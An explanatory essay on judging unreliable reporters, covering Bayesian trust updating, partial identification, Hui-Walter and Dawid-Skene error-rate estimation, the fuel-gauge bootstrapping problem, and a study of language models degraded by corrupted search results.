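Another reviewer accepted that participants departed from the study's simple Bayesian models, but not that they had stopped reasoning in a Bayesian way, since a richer model that included habits or other goals might fit their behavior. In the first round of reviews of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, a reviewer also asked whether the effects were specific to lying or would have occurred with any noisy source. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. The distinction may not matter much for an agent judging its own success, because the same s and f describe both a liar and a broken instrument.

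The technician's customers err mostly towards yes, which also makes them unlike a reporter who lies in both directions. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, studied sources that leaned towards favourable or unfavourable reports. Participants could tell these sources from unbiased ones and corrected for the bias, but not enough. After dealing with biased sources, they also saw bias in unbiased ones.

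### Language models with false evidence and with none

These experiments always gave people some report, so they don't directly compare bad reports with no reports. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, using language models that look things up before answering a question. Their "feedback" is evidence about the question and doesn't tell the model whether its answer was right, but they still ask whether the model would be better off without it.

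In the main tests, a model could search a set of encyclopedia pages, read the results and search again, for up to eight steps. Only the search results differed between conditions. Searches returned real evidence in the clean condition, paragraphs from the wrong pages in the corrupted condition, and no evidence in the "no feedback" condition, where the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

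Zhang and colleagues used two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page, and the score, called F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The task in FEVER is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, and the score is the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Test and model | Clean | No feedback | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
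| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, models scored lower with corrupted feedback than with none. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o had the highest score without feedback and the largest drop with corrupted feedback, about 50 points. These are small or older models (the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024), and GPT-4o was tested on only 100 questions, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems.

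Some of the scores are too low for false beliefs alone to explain. A model that picked FEVER verdicts at random would get far more than 3% right. I think many runs never reached a usable answer.

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o took an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when the feedback was corrupted, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as floundering. Part of the loss may therefore come from steps used on useless pages, and an observation that takes up part of a limited budget isn't free in Good's sense.

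Even when the false search results were pages on a related topic that lacked the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, well below its 22.3 without feedback. A better search tool raised its score with uncorrupted results to 54.9, but its score with corrupted results was still 4.8. In a small trial with school mathematics problems, the same model got 83% right with a working calculator, 52% without its help and 14% with a calculator whose results were off by about a tenth. The faulty calculator gave the same wrong result each time the model repeated a calculation, so rechecking would have seemed to confirm the error.

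Models recovered when later evidence was reliable. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below its score with clean searches and well above its score without feedback. GPT-4o also performed well after a single corrupted result at the start, and its performance collapsed only when the corruption continued.

Zhang and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results and warned the models that feedback might be unreliable. The warning raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The models often hedged more when the evidence was false, but in Qwen2.5-7B's runs, more hedging at the first step was associated with failure, so doubtful wording didn't show that the model had discounted the evidence.

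The other remedy ran each search twice and discarded the result unless the two versions largely agreed. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, this filter never let a corrupted result through. But it would have passed the faulty calculator's results every time, because that error repeats. It also discarded good results, accepting only about half of all results with 30% corruption. The model's score rose by just 0.5 points at that level, compared with 5.9 points with 70% corruption.

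For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter lowered the score at every level of corruption, by up to 4.8 points. When the filter discards a result, the model has to rely on its own knowledge, and Llama scored only 2.9 without feedback. Qwen2.5-7B's results fit this explanation. With 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the questions it could answer without feedback and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, though that small loss could be chance.

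## When the reporter's reliability is unknown

The technician cures fewer lines when she believes the company's false figure for f. If she discards that figure, she has only the customers' answers, and 83 yeses in 100 are consistent with many success rates. If customers press yes after 95% of cures, she could be curing 20% of lines if they also press yes after 80% of failures, or 86% if they press yes after only 10% of failures.

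### Why more reports don't help

The equation q = f + (s - f)p has three unknowns, and she can estimate only q from the reports. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and p is not identified here. A million reports would give her q to three decimal places, but both explanations would fit that figure equally well. The order of the answers doesn't help either if the calls are independent, because each answer is then a yes with probability 0.83 under both explanations, which makes any sequence equally probable under both.

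*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) proves that a single reporter's reports are generally consistent with a continuous range of error rates, even if every case comes with a score that helps predict its outcome. In one of the paper's examples, the share of favourable reports rises from 35% for the lowest scores to 65% for the highest. This fits a reporter with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 if the success rate rises from 25% to 75%, but it fits one with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 equally well if the success rate rises from 31% to 69%. So the technician couldn't solve her problem just by sorting her calls with a remote line test.

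People who start with different priors won't come to agree here, as they usually would after seeing enough of the same evidence. Each answer multiplies the probabilities of both explanations by the same number, so if the technician starts out thinking they are equally likely, she always will. She can still rule out other combinations. With s = 0.95, f = 0.10 and p = 0.20, only 27% of customers would press yes, and 100 answers are plenty to reject that.

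Suppose instead that she knows s is 0.95 but considers every value of f and p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After unlimited reports, she still thinks the success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 87%, with an average of 58%. A more suspicious colleague, who thinks f is between 0.70 and 1, ends up with a range of 0 to 52% and an average of 29%. They have seen the same reports and agree about q, but more reports won't bring their estimates of p any closer together.

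*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) analyzes almost unanimous reports about an event whose rate is unknown. Witnesses err equally often in both directions, at an unknown rate below 20%. Many report that the event didn't happen, and one reports that it did. As the number of agreeing witnesses grows, the estimated rates of both the event and the errors approach zero, so the agent does learn from the reports. But the two estimates fall at about the same pace, and the probability that the lone witness is right approaches 0.5. For the technician, this would mean that after thousands of yeses, a single no is about as likely to come from a slip of the finger as from a broken line.

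The limit of 0.5 comes from Palonen's uniform priors. If the prior density for the error rate were proportional to the rate near zero, making near-perfect witnesses less plausible, the limit would be one third. Palonen acknowledges that the result also depends on errors being symmetric. If the technician's customers might press yes after nearly every failure, they could all press yes even if the technician had cured none of them.

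### What she can still say

If the technician assumes limits on the error rates, she can calculate limits on p. With s fixed at 0.95, p = (0.83 - f) / (0.95 - f), which falls as f rises.

| Highest f she considers possible | Range for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 86% to 87% |
| 0.50 | 73% to 87% |
| 0.70 | 52% to 87% |
| 0.80 | 20% to 87% |
| 0.83 | 0% to 87% |

The upper limit assumes that no customer ever presses yes after a failure. The lower limit depends heavily on the largest f that she is willing to consider. Raising that f from 0.10 to 0.50 lowers the limit by only 13 points, but raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the limit by 32. If she knows only that s is between 0.90 and 1 and allows f to be as high as 0.80, the range widens to 15–92%. With no limits on s and f, any success rate is possible.

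The economist Charles Manski developed this approach under the name partial identification. The analyst reports every value that fits the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend, and shows how adding assumptions narrows the range. Manski's best-known bounds deal with missing data. In the earlier case, 24 of the technician's 100 customers answered, all truthfully, and 20 of them said yes. The success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if every silent customer still had a fault, to 96%, if none did. The true rate was 20%, the lowest value in the range.

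A wide range can still settle some choices. If the reset's success rate is between 20% and 87%, a remedy that fixes 90% of lines is better and one that fixes 15% is worse. But she can't tell whether a router that fixes 60% would be better.

### What a known success rate adds

If she knows p from another source, she can learn something about her customers. Suppose engineers find in a survey that resets cure 20% of lines. Then 0.2s + 0.8f = 0.83, which is still one equation with two unknowns. But if a yes is at least as likely after a cure as after a failure, f must lie between about 0.79 and 0.83. Most calls are failures, so most of the yeses must come from them. She learns much less about s, which could be anything from 0.83 to 1.

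A second group of lines with a different known success rate would make it possible to calculate both error rates, provided that customers in the two groups have the same error rates. Suppose resets cure 60% of lines in the second group and 89% of customers there press yes. The success rate is then 40 points higher than in the first group and the favourable share is 6 points higher, so s - f = 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15, which makes f 0.80 and s 0.95.

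An even simpler method is to look at cases where the outcome is hardly in doubt. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, credit Greenberg and Jekel with the idea of estimating a test's false positive rate where a disease is rare and its false negative rate where it is common. The technician could look at customers with cut cables, which a reset can't repair. The share who press yes estimates f, though these customers may not behave like her others.

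### Adding more reporters

Hui and Walter's own method needs no known success rates. It uses two reporters and two groups, and the reason for that becomes clear from counting. With two reporters there are four possible pairs of answers, whose shares add up to one, so each group supplies three independent numbers. If the error rates are the same in every group, the counts are:

| Reporters | Groups | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
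|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Two reporters aren't enough to determine how reliable each one is from a single group. In an example by Hanada and Futami, half of all outcomes are successes, and two reporters agree 62% of the time. The four possible pairs of answers would occur in the same proportions whether the first reporter is right 65% of the time and the second 90%, or the other way round.

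For two reporters and two groups, the method requires three assumptions. The reporters must be conditionally independent, meaning that if you already know the true outcome, one reporter's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Each reporter must have the same error rates in both groups, and the groups must have different success rates.

Suppose the technician also has a program that tests each line remotely and reports whether it works. Unknown to her, its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-favourable rate 0.30. Her resets cure 20% of copper lines and 60% of fibre lines, which she doesn't know either. She sees the following:

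| | Customer says yes | Program says yes | Both say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper lines | 83% | 42% | 36.3% |
| Fibre lines | 89% | 66% | 60.9% |

From copper to fibre, the customers' share rises by 6 points and the program's by 24. Both increases come from the same difference in success rates, so s - f must be four times as large for the program as for the customers. She then looks at how often both answers are yes. If the answers were unrelated, this would happen on 0.83 × 0.42, or 34.9%, of copper lines. The actual figure is 1.4 points higher, and on fibre lines the excess is 2.2 points. Under the assumptions, this excess equals the customers' s - f times the program's s - f times p(1 - p). Hanada and Futami give a formula for solving these equations. Here, the customers' s and f must have a sum of 1.75 and a product of 0.76, which makes them 0.95 and 0.80. The success rates are then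 20% on copper and 60% on fibre.

When a reporter is this unreliable, a small change in the inputs can change the estimate a lot. If the customers' share for fibre lines were 88% instead of 89% and nothing else changed, the estimated success rate for fibre lines would be 48% instead of 60%.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The sanatorium study had also tested 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them, close to the estimates. This is encouraging, but Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence when tests work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were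 both skin tests. The data also provided only six numbers to estimate six unknowns, which left none to test the assumption.

Treating one reporter as always right and judging the other against it would be easier, but it biases the other's estimated error rates. Walter and Irwig make this point about the temptation to assume that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis. If the technician took her customers' answers as the truth, the program would seem to recognise only 44% of cured copper lines, when it really recognises 90%, and she might well discard it even though it is the better reporter.

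### Three reporters

With three conditionally independent reporters, one group is enough to estimate their error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate several observers' error rates when a patient's true response is unavailable. The algorithm can start from a rough guess at each outcome, such as the majority answer. It estimates each reporter's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to calculate a new probability for each outcome, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm slow but sure, although Hanada and Futami caution that a finite run may miss the best solution.

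The method works because only the outcome links the reporters' answers. Each pair agrees more often than chance, by an amount that depends on p and on the two reporters' gaps, s - f. Having three pairs makes it possible to separate the reporters from one another, and the pattern of all three answers then shows how far p is from one half. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states the condition on the reporters in terms of matrices of error rates. For two outcomes, the condition is that s and f differ for each of the three reporters.

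For reporters like the technician's customers, this is much harder in practice than in theory. Suppose three people in each house answer independently, each with s = 0.95 and f = 0.80. Any given pair would both say yes in 69.25% of houses, compared with 68.89% if their answers were unrelated. She would need answers from about 6,000 houses to distinguish that difference from chance at two standard errors, and from about 100,000 to do the same for the three-way pattern. If each person were right 90% of the time, about 40 houses would be enough.

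*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), which is about combining several experts' outlines of organs or tumours in medical scans, lists further conditions. Either outcome must not be too rare, as it would be if the target filled only 0.5% of a scan. The experts must also work independently, but people trained at the same institution may share biases. A later section covers reporters whose errors are connected.

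Hanada and Futami tested how adjusting programs' predicted probabilities to unreliable reports affects calibration error, the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. On a data set about incomes, the error was 6.6 percentage points before any adjustment. It rose to 9.2 when they adjusted the predictions to the average of several simulated reporters' reports. When they first estimated the reporters' error rates and corrected for them, it fell to 0.8.

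Even with simulated reporters that met the method's assumptions, one of the three ways of adjusting the predictions made them worse on one of the four data sets. Hanada and Futami also used labels that people had given to pictures of animals and vehicles, where the assumptions may not hold. Adjusting the predictions to these labels without correction made them score better against the labels but worse against the reference answers. With the correction, the predictions scored better against the reference answers and worse against the labels.

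### Swapping success and failure

Even when all these conditions hold, there are always two solutions, no matter how many reporters are added. Swapping "success" and "failure" changes p to 1 - p and swaps each reporter's s and f, but the probability of every pattern of answers stays the same. The technician's customers might have s = 0.95 and f = 0.80 with a success rate of 20%, or s = 0.80 and f = 0.95 with a success rate of 80%. In the second case, they press yes slightly more often when the line is broken.

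Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that a test of any practical value is more likely to be positive in people who have the disease. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) describes software that fits Dawid and Skene's model and handles the problem with a prior. The default prior assumes that each rater is right about 60% of the time, and it has about the same weight as eight earlier observations. This assumption is weak and usually reasonable, but it has to come from outside the reports. If the reporters around an agent consistently preferred failures, the agent would mistake its failures for successes and its successes for failures.

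### Updating trust and belief together

The statistical methods estimate error rates from many cases. Philosophers have more often asked how to judge a single reporter whose reliability is unknown. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two Bayesian models in which each report changes both the agent's belief in the claim and its trust in the reporter.

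In the model of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reporter is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, who says yes with probability a whatever the truth. Let h be the prior probability of success and r the prior probability that the reporter is reliable. A yes can come from a reliable reporter after a success, with probability rh, or from a randomiser, with probability (1 - r)a. The new trust after a yes is therefore

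r′ = rh / (rh + (1 - r)a).

This is higher than r only if h is greater than rh + (1 - r)a, which simplifies to h > a. So a favourable report raises trust only if success was more probable beforehand than a yes from an unreliable source. The new belief in success is

h′ = h(r + (1 - r)a) / (rh + (1 - r)a),

which is higher than h whenever there is some chance that the reporter is reliable, provided the outcome was in doubt.

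The technician's customers fit this model with r = 0.15 and a = 0.94. With h = 0.20, a yes raises her belief in a cure to 23%, as before, but lowers her trust in that customer from 15% to about 4%. A no raises her trust to about 70%, because an honest customer would usually say no. If she believed that she cured 97% of lines, a yes would raise her trust very slightly. The next section discusses the danger of judging reporters by whether they agree with one's opinion of oneself.

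The other model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows every degree of reliability. A reporter gives the true answer with probability c, which ranges from 0, for a systematic liar, to 1. The agent has a probability distribution over c with mean m. A yes multiplies the odds of success by m / (1 - m), so the probability of success stays the same if m is one half and falls if m is lower. A yes also multiplies the probability of each value of c by a factor proportional to hc + (1 - h)(1 - c), where h is the agent's prior probability of success. Trust in the reporter therefore rises after a yes if h is above one half and falls if h is below it.

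In experiments by Collins and colleagues, people revised their trust in a source according to how expected its claim was. They also weighed claims according to how reliable the source seemed. In one scenario, either a nurse or a drug addict recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a cough.

This way of reasoning can lead people to disagree. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that two Bayesian agents with the same prior for a hypothesis can move in opposite directions on the same mixed evidence because they trust different sources. Suppose a technician and her manager both think a line is 50% likely to be cured. The customer says it is, and the program says it isn't. The technician thinks the customer is 80% likely to be reliable and the program 20%, and her manager thinks the reverse. In Bovens and Hartmann's model,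 where an unreliable reporter answers at random, here saying yes half the time, she ends up 86% sure of a cure and he ends up 14% sure. If both reporters kept repeating their answers, these beliefs would move towards 94% and 6%.

### Simulated agents that learn whom to trust

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test whether updating trust makes beliefs more accurate. In each run, a claim was either true or false, and an agent received ten reports about it from one reporter. Hahn and colleagues varied how often the reporter was right, from never to always, and how often claims were true. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. One agent updated its trust using Olsson's model, starting from an average trust of two thirds, while another kept its trust fixed at 0.66.

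When the agents started with a 50% belief in the claim, updating trust made surprisingly little difference to their accuracy. In the same simulated world, an agent based on Bovens and Hartmann's model did almost exactly as well as Olsson's. The fixed-trust agent was usually wrong about the reporter's reliability, but it still tended to move towards the truth when the reporter was right more often than not. None of the agents coped with reporters who were usually wrong.

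A systematic liar is hard to detect because lies can be just as consistent as the truth. Ten yeses could come from an honest reporter about a true claim or from a liar about a false one. If true and false claims are equally common, only the agent's initial trust favours one explanation over the other. Olsson's agent started with a prior in which the density of c, the probability that a report is correct, was proportional to c. If an agent with that prior updates exactly by Bayes' rule, ten yeses raise its belief in the claim from 50% to 92%, and a hundred raise it to 99%. If the reporter is a liar, the agent becomes more and more certain of something false. Starting with neither trust nor distrust would avoid the mistake, but then the agent would learn nothing from the reporter.

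An agent that knows the base rate, meaning how often such claims are true, can compare the reports with it. If only 5% of claims are true, a reporter who says yes ten times in a row looks suspicious. With that base rate, the same exact calculation gives a 37% chance that the claim is true, and average trust falls from 67% to 44%. In the simulations, the Olsson agent's trust came close to the reporter's real reliability when it knew the base rate and the base rate was near 0 or 1. Its beliefs improved less than its trust did. With extreme base rates, it relied so heavily on what it already knew that it almost ignored the reports, and with highly reliable reporters it did worse than the fixed-trust agent.

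As a shortcut, the simulated agents also treated their belief in the claim and their trust in the reporter as independent each time a new report arrived. But earlier reports link the two, because if a reporter has said yes and the claim is false, the reporter was wrong. Ignoring this link makes the agent give too much weight to agreement. After two yeses, Olsson's agent is 80% sure of the claim, when the exact answer is 75%. After ten, it is more than 99.9% sure instead of 92%.

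The order of the reports then matters too. The agent's belief ends at 56% if it hears three yeses followed by three noes, and at 44% if it hears the noes first. The first three reports move its belief and raise its trust in the reporter. The next three contradict that belief, so they look like mistakes, which lowers the agent's trust and makes them count for less. An agent that kept track of every combination of belief and reliability would end at 50% in either order. The first agent would also reach 50% if it received all six reports at once and interpreted them with the trust it had at the start.

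## Why reports cannot vouch for the reporter

An agent that doesn't know how reliable its reporters are might try to find out from their record. The technician never sees an outcome, but she has a long file of answers. If she believes each answer and then counts how often her customers were right, she will find that they were right every time. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Most agree that something is wrong with it, but they disagree about what it is.

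### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The standard example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, though she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. One morning the gauge reads "full". She believes the tank is full, and since she can see what the gauge reads, she concludes the reading is correct. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days, she has ten correct readings and no errors, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

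Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and inductive reasoning are all reliable, so every step seems justified under the theory, including the last, even though she has never compared the gauge with the tank.

The technician can do the same with her customers. When a customer presses yes, she believes the line is fixed and marks the answer correct. When a customer presses no, she believes the line is still broken and marks that answer correct too. After 100 calls, she has marked all 100 answers correct and concludes that her customers never misreport. In the running example, only 35 of the answers are correct (19 yeses and 16 noes), and she would have counted 100 even if none were.

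### Which step to reject

Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out the argument as a chain. In slightly simplified form:

1. When the gauge reads "full", Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full.
2. She knows what the gauge reads, and the two facts together entail that the reading is correct, so she is justified in believing that as well.
3. The same goes for every other day, so she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days.
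4. Ten days without an error strongly support reliability, so she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

Stewart Cohen's work challenges step 1. He argues that if a theory says someone can gain knowledge from a source without knowing that the source is reliable, it makes knowledge of reliability too easy to get. If Roxanne can't learn about her tank from the gauge without first knowing that the gauge is reliable, the argument can't start.

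The requirement threatens to rule out all knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects it with an ancient puzzle, the problem of the criterion. To know that a source is reliable, a person has to know that some of what it delivers is true. She could learn this from a second source, but she would first have to know that the second source was reliable, and eventually she would run out of sources. William Alston argued that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on it at some point.

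Several philosophers have tried to keep the requirement and avoid the scepticism. Cohen holds that people have some justification for trusting perception before they gather any evidence. Crispin Wright holds that they are entitled to trust it by default. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wright's defence seems to show only that trusting perception is practical, which a sceptic can accept. Barnett proposes demanding prior evidence of reliability for external sources, such as gauges and other people, but not for a person's own faculties. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues against the requirement. He holds that rejecting step 1 over-intellectualises knowledge, since a small child can presumably know that there is a dog in the room without having any view about whether eyesight is reliable.

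The technician gives up much less by rejecting step 1. Nobody is entitled to assume without evidence that customers answer automated messages accurately, and she can look elsewhere for evidence of their accuracy without doubting what she sees herself.

Rejecting step 2 means denying that justification always carries over to what a justified belief entails. Bradley (2014), in *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems*, defends a solution of this general type. On such a view, Roxanne's evidence has to rule out only the alternatives that are relevant to her question. When she asks how much fuel she has, these are the other fuel levels. When she asks whether the gauge works, they include cases where the gauge and tank disagree, which her evidence can't rule out. Oddly, she then believes that the tank is full and sees that the gauge reads "full", but still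 has to withhold judgement on whether the gauge is right.

Small doubts add up, but ten days is too short for them to undermine step 3. A reader can be justified in believing each claim in a long book without being justified in believing that the book contains no mistakes. But Barnett calculates that a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of making no errors in ten readings.

That leaves the inductive step, from ten correct readings to a reliable gauge. If the gauge has five possible readings and picks one at random each day, it will be right ten days running about once in ten million tries. Someone justified in believing that all ten readings were correct could hardly stay undecided about whether the gauge is reliable. Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem arises even without induction. If Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always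 wrong, one "correct" reading is enough to prove that it is always right.

Barnett thinks that Jonathan Weisberg's account fits most naturally with rejecting step 4. Under Weisberg's No Feedback principle, roughly, an agent who has drawn conclusions from a set of premises can't use those conclusions to support a further one that the premises wouldn't make probable by themselves. Roxanne's premises are ten readings. If these don't make it probable that the gauge is reliable, redescribing them as ten correct readings can't do so either. This seems to describe her mistake correctly, but it leaves open what she should have believed about the tank in the meantime.

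One can also accept the conclusion, as James Van Cleve does. He argues that any theory immune to bootstrapping will be open to scepticism, and he prefers bootstrapping. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses another option for reliabilists, which is to argue that their theory doesn't endorse bootstrapping because the process is unreliable. People can apply it to bad sources as easily as to good ones, and it approves them all, so it often produces false beliefs. Vogel objected that it is unclear which process to assess, that reliabilism would lose an important part of its motivation, and that someone would have to explain where the unreliability enters. The paper credits Weisberg with answering the third objection.

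### Trusting a source slightly too much

Requiring some prior evidence of reliability isn't enough to prevent bootstrapping. Barnett adapts a case of Weisberg's in which Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time and thinks the two equally likely. Each day he reads it and becomes completely certain of the air pressure. After 100 days, he counts 100 correct readings. A barometer that was right 95% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting them all right, so he concludes that his is perfect. Charles was entitled to be confident in each reading, but slightly less than certain.

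Barnett's remedy is to limit confidence in a reading to the source's expected reliability. This is the average, m, from Olsson and Angere's model. For Charles, it is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 95% = 97.5%.

The limit applies when both answers are equally likely to be true and the source errs equally often in each direction. Otherwise Bayes' rule gives the right figure.

Anyone who goes above the limit is bootstrapping by degrees. If a source is either perfect or right half the time, and r is the probability that it is perfect, then confidence in each answer should be r + 0.5(1 - r). When r is 0.5, this is 75%. An agent that is 90% confident in every answer is reasoning as if r were 0.8, so it has raised its trust in the source by 30 percentage points without learning anything about it.

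### Investigations that can't go against the hypothesis

Titelbaum traces the discomfort with Roxanne's procedure to the older idea that an investigation can't support a claim it couldn't have undermined. He calls an inquiry into a claim "no-lose" when the agent isn't justified in believing the claim at the start, knows that the inquiry won't justify her in believing the claim is false, and knows that if the claim is true, the inquiry will justify her in believing it.

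Titelbaum gives the example of a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests. If the rumour is true, the stories must be true as well, and if it is false, the jester must invent convincing ones. The rumour happens to be true, and so are the stories. A theory that lets true stories justify the king's belief would allow him to confirm the rumour by ordering evidence for it, which Titelbaum calls absurd.

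Vogel had considered an objection to this kind of diagnosis. The process by which a person knows she is conscious can never produce the conclusion that she isn't, yet it surely gives her knowledge. Titelbaum replies that a conscious person is always justified in believing she is conscious, so she never meets the first condition.

A theory can rule out no-lose investigations through scepticism, rejecting step 2 or default entitlement, as already mentioned. Titelbaum adds a fourth way, which is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. The king could then notice, once the stories were over, that he still had no justification for believing the rumour. Since he knows that true stories would have given him justification, he could infer that these were false, so the investigation could count against the rumour.

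### The test in terms of probabilities

Titelbaum's conditions concern justification, but there is a similar result for probabilities that is easier to prove. Let R be the hypothesis that a reporter is reliable, U the hypothesis that it is unreliable in some specified way, and E whatever the agent observes. The odds form of Bayes' rule works for reporters just as it does for lines:

P(R | E) / P(U | E) = [P(R) / P(U)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | U)].

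The observation E raises the odds that the reporter is reliable only if E would have been less probable with an unreliable reporter.

The technician's procedure marks every answer correct, whether or not her customers are honest. The likelihood ratio of a "correct" mark is therefore 1, and 100 such marks leave the odds of honesty unchanged. If she had seen the lines and found ten answers correct, those answers would have favoured honesty by about 36,000 to 1, because honest customers are right every time and hers are right 35% of the time.

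She has actually observed only the yeses and noes, which can themselves be evidence, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Roxanne lacks even this evidence. If she thinks all five fuel levels are equally likely, a reading of "full" has a probability of one fifth whether the gauge is accurate or random, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

The same mathematics shows that any investigation that could raise the agent's probability could also lower it. As in the proof of Good's theorem, the agent's probabilities after the possible results must average out to the one it started with, so if only one result is possible, the probability can't change.

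Vogel's case of consciousness passes this test. An unconscious person gets no verdict, so receiving one is not guaranteed, even though the verdict is always the same.

### Predictions that the reports could contradict

An agent can still sometimes use a source's output when testing the source. Scientists often use a theory to interpret the measurements that test it. For example, a student can use the gas law and one set of measurements of a gas to calculate the law's constant, then use the law with that constant to predict a second set. The law helps produce its own test, but the second set of measurements could still contradict it.

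The philosopher Clark Glymour built an account of evidence around such cases, and he too called it bootstrapping. He required that the reasoning not guarantee a favourable result regardless of the measurements. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) draw on that older discussion to argue that Weisberg's blanket rejection of bootstrapping is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's argument.

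A test must allow a contrary result to provide support, but that alone is not enough. In *Glymour on evidential relevance* (1983), David Christensen argued that Glymour's condition still counted plainly irrelevant evidence as support. Glymour then added another condition to exclude Christensen's counterexamples, as Żytkow (1986) recounts. A test that risks a contrary result is still worthless if the probability ratio is close to one. Suppose the technician decides to call her customers honest if the number of yeses is even. The result could easily go against them, but an even number is about as likely from honest customers as from dishonest ones.

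Roxanne can do better using only her gauge and the knowledge that a tank doesn't refill itself. In Titelbaum's version, her brother may drive the car or add fuel between readings, so she can't expect any pattern. Without him, she could take five readings on a long drive with no stops for fuel and check that the needle never rises. An accurate gauge will always pass this test. A gauge that shows one of five levels at random will pass 126 times in 3,125, or about 4% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the gauge is accurate rather than random by about 25.

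A gauge stuck at "full" would pass every time. To rule that out, she has to predict that the needle will fall, and ideally by how much. Alvin Goldman draws the same distinction in discussing vision. If eyesight were unreliable at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice, but systematic errors could be perfectly consistent. The technician's customers are closer to the stuck gauge, so she can learn little from the consistency of their answers.

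She needs a prediction that would probably fail if the yeses were false. The ring-back rates from the earlier example, 5% for cured lines and 60% for broken ones, give her one. If everyone who presses yes has a cured line, about 1 in 20 of them should ring back within a week. If only 23% do, and polite customers are no less likely than others to complain later, about 9 or 10 in 20 should ring back. If she follows 20 customers who pressed yes and 9 of them ring, that result is about 900,000 times more probable with her actual customers than with honest ones. If none ring, the result is more than 100,000 times more probable with honest customers. She can run this test without visiting any houses, but she needs to get the two ring-back rates from somewhere other than the customers' yeses.

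### Asking a source about itself

A source that testifies to its own reliability is the hardest case for a simple ban on circular reasoning. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. By the probabilistic test, whether it is ridiculous depends on what dishonest men would say.

Barnett imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either and asks whether he is a knight. A knight always says yes and a fool says yes half the time, so a knight is twice as likely as a fool to say yes. A yes therefore raises the probability that he is a knight from one half to two thirds. The yes is evidence, even though it comes from the source whose reliability is in question, because the islander might have said no, whereas Roxanne's procedure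 was bound to produce a "correct" mark.

An islander's claim to be a knight is weaker evidence than his word on other matters. If he says that another islander is a knight, and the odds of that were also even beforehand, Carol should be three quarters confident that he is right. A fool's mistakes about other people include both calling fools knights and calling knights fools, but his mistakes about himself are all false claims to be a knight.

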